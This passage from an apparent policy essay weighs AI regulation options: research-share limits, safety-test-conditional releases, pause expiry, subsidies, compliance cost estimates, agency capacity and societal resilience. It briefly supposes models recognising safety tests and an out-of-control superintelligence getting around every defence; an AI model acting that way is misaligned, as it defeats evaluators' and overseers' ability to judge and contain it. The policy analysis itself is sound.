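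A training threshold measures only a model's size, so a law with a low threshold also needs an exemption based on the model's purpose. Labs would then be tempted to describe general models as narrow ones. Some narrow models are dangerous too, since a system that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin, so an exemption for biology should keep safeguards against that use.

A limit on capability research could leave existing products alone and even improve access to them. If the racing labs in Gan's model halved their research share, the customers' share of compute would rise from 45% to 70%, while the takeoff period would lengthen only from 18 months to about 22. Under the common rule with a 12-month limit on delay, customers would get about 87%, nearly twice their original share. People would wait longer for better models but could use the current ones more. The labs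 might respond by buying fewer chips, which would shrink this gain.

Rules can also tighten or lapse as evidence comes in. Bostrom considers a new system whose chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, for an average of 50%. Dangerous systems fail safety tests more often than safe ones. With the probabilities he assumes, one pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20%, while one failure raises it to about 80%. Provided that models don't recognise the tests, a conditional rule can allow a system that passes to be released sooner and hold back one that fails, whereas a fixed delay treats both alike.

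An expiry date would guard against another of Bostrom's worries, that officials might keep extending a short pause until it became permanent. But an abrupt end could be dangerous. If a lab's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the lab would end a one-year pause with four times as much compute and could then advance very fast. Relaxing the limit in steps would reduce that jump.

Governments can also subsidise safety research, which causes no delay if it uses extra compute. Gan assumes that this research has diminishing returns, so raising its share of compute from 5% to 20% makes researchers learn only 1.5 times as fast. A subsidy may also encourage labs to take bigger gambles. Binder (2021) warns in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors will accept more danger than humanity should.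 Subsidies would therefore do more good alongside a limit on the pace of development.

The cautious public project that the Chicago economists recommend would combine safety research with some control over the frontier. If it had a lead, it could use the time for testing without having to satisfy shareholders. But judging by Anthropic's $895 billion of spending commitments, it would be very expensive to build a project that private labs took seriously as a competitor. Officials might also become as eager to win as the companies. A government that started a project in a hurry to beat China would probably not run it as cautiously as these economists recommend.

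### What the rules cost

The most prominent American cost estimate comes from CCIA, a trade group for technology companies. It says overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is additional tax revenue, which the group's chief economist expects from faster AI adoption. Compliance costs could therefore make up very little of the total.

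The projected tax revenue of $561 billion over ten years, or about $56 billion a year, rests on a strong assumption. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so repealing state AI laws would have to raise output by about $330 billion a year, or 1%. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to the same analysis, and many state AI laws deal with matters such as deepfakes, so repealing them seems unlikely to raise output that much.

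A similar dispute began in Europe in 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, predicted that the proposed AI Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. It relied on a study for the European Commission. Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who co-wrote that study, replied that the compliance costs applied only to high-risk systems, and that only companies with none of the required safeguards already in place would bear them in full.

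Reporting rules can demand very little work from companies. Winter and Bullock describe one that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned. By their account, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Delays cost far more. In the earlier examples, an audit cost $5 million, while releasing a model a month late cost a lab $210 million in profit. An estimate of what a strict safety law would cost should therefore focus on how long it delays useful products.

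### Capacity and resilience

Winter and Bullock propose building up governments' capacity before imposing heavy obligations on companies. Governments would spend almost without limit on expert staff, model testing and secure ways to share information, but would require little of companies beyond reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. They think the spending would be justified even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money.

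Winter and Bullock give two reasons for this order. First, legislators are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on digital home recording that personal computers soon made obsolete. Second, building a competent agency takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger will act too late or too harshly. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about ten times as much money as its American equivalent, and Winter and Bullock consider even that far too little.

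Stronger agencies might regulate too eagerly or serve a government that wants to punish its opponents. Winter and Bullock accept both dangers. They rely on elected officials to supervise the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers off their list, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

The greater difficulty is timing. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A legislature that waited for unmistakable evidence might have only those three months to pass a law. Winter and Bullock suggest part of the solution with "if-then" rules, which take effect when a specified event occurs. Congress could pass a limit on research shares now and have it start when AI can automate most machine-learning engineering. An agency with good access to the labs would have to recognise when that happens.

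In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, which they consider the most neglected defence. They accept that AI will transform society and may automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think how quickly people and organisations adapt will determine how soon the effects arrive, and they call for institutional reform.

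Resilience measures include offline backups for hospitals, manual controls for power grids and checks on who orders synthetic DNA. They help whether an attack comes from an American model, a Chinese model or an undisclosed one, and they don't delay any useful product. They work much better against hacking and biological attacks than against a superintelligence that people have lost control of, which might find ways around every defence.

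Resilience also affects how long it is worth waiting. With 50 years of benefits at stake and a 20% risk, a one-year delay that removes a tenth of the danger gains people alive today as much as it loses them. If better defences had already cut the risk to 10%, the same delay would lower it by only 1 percentage point, and they would lose more than they gained.
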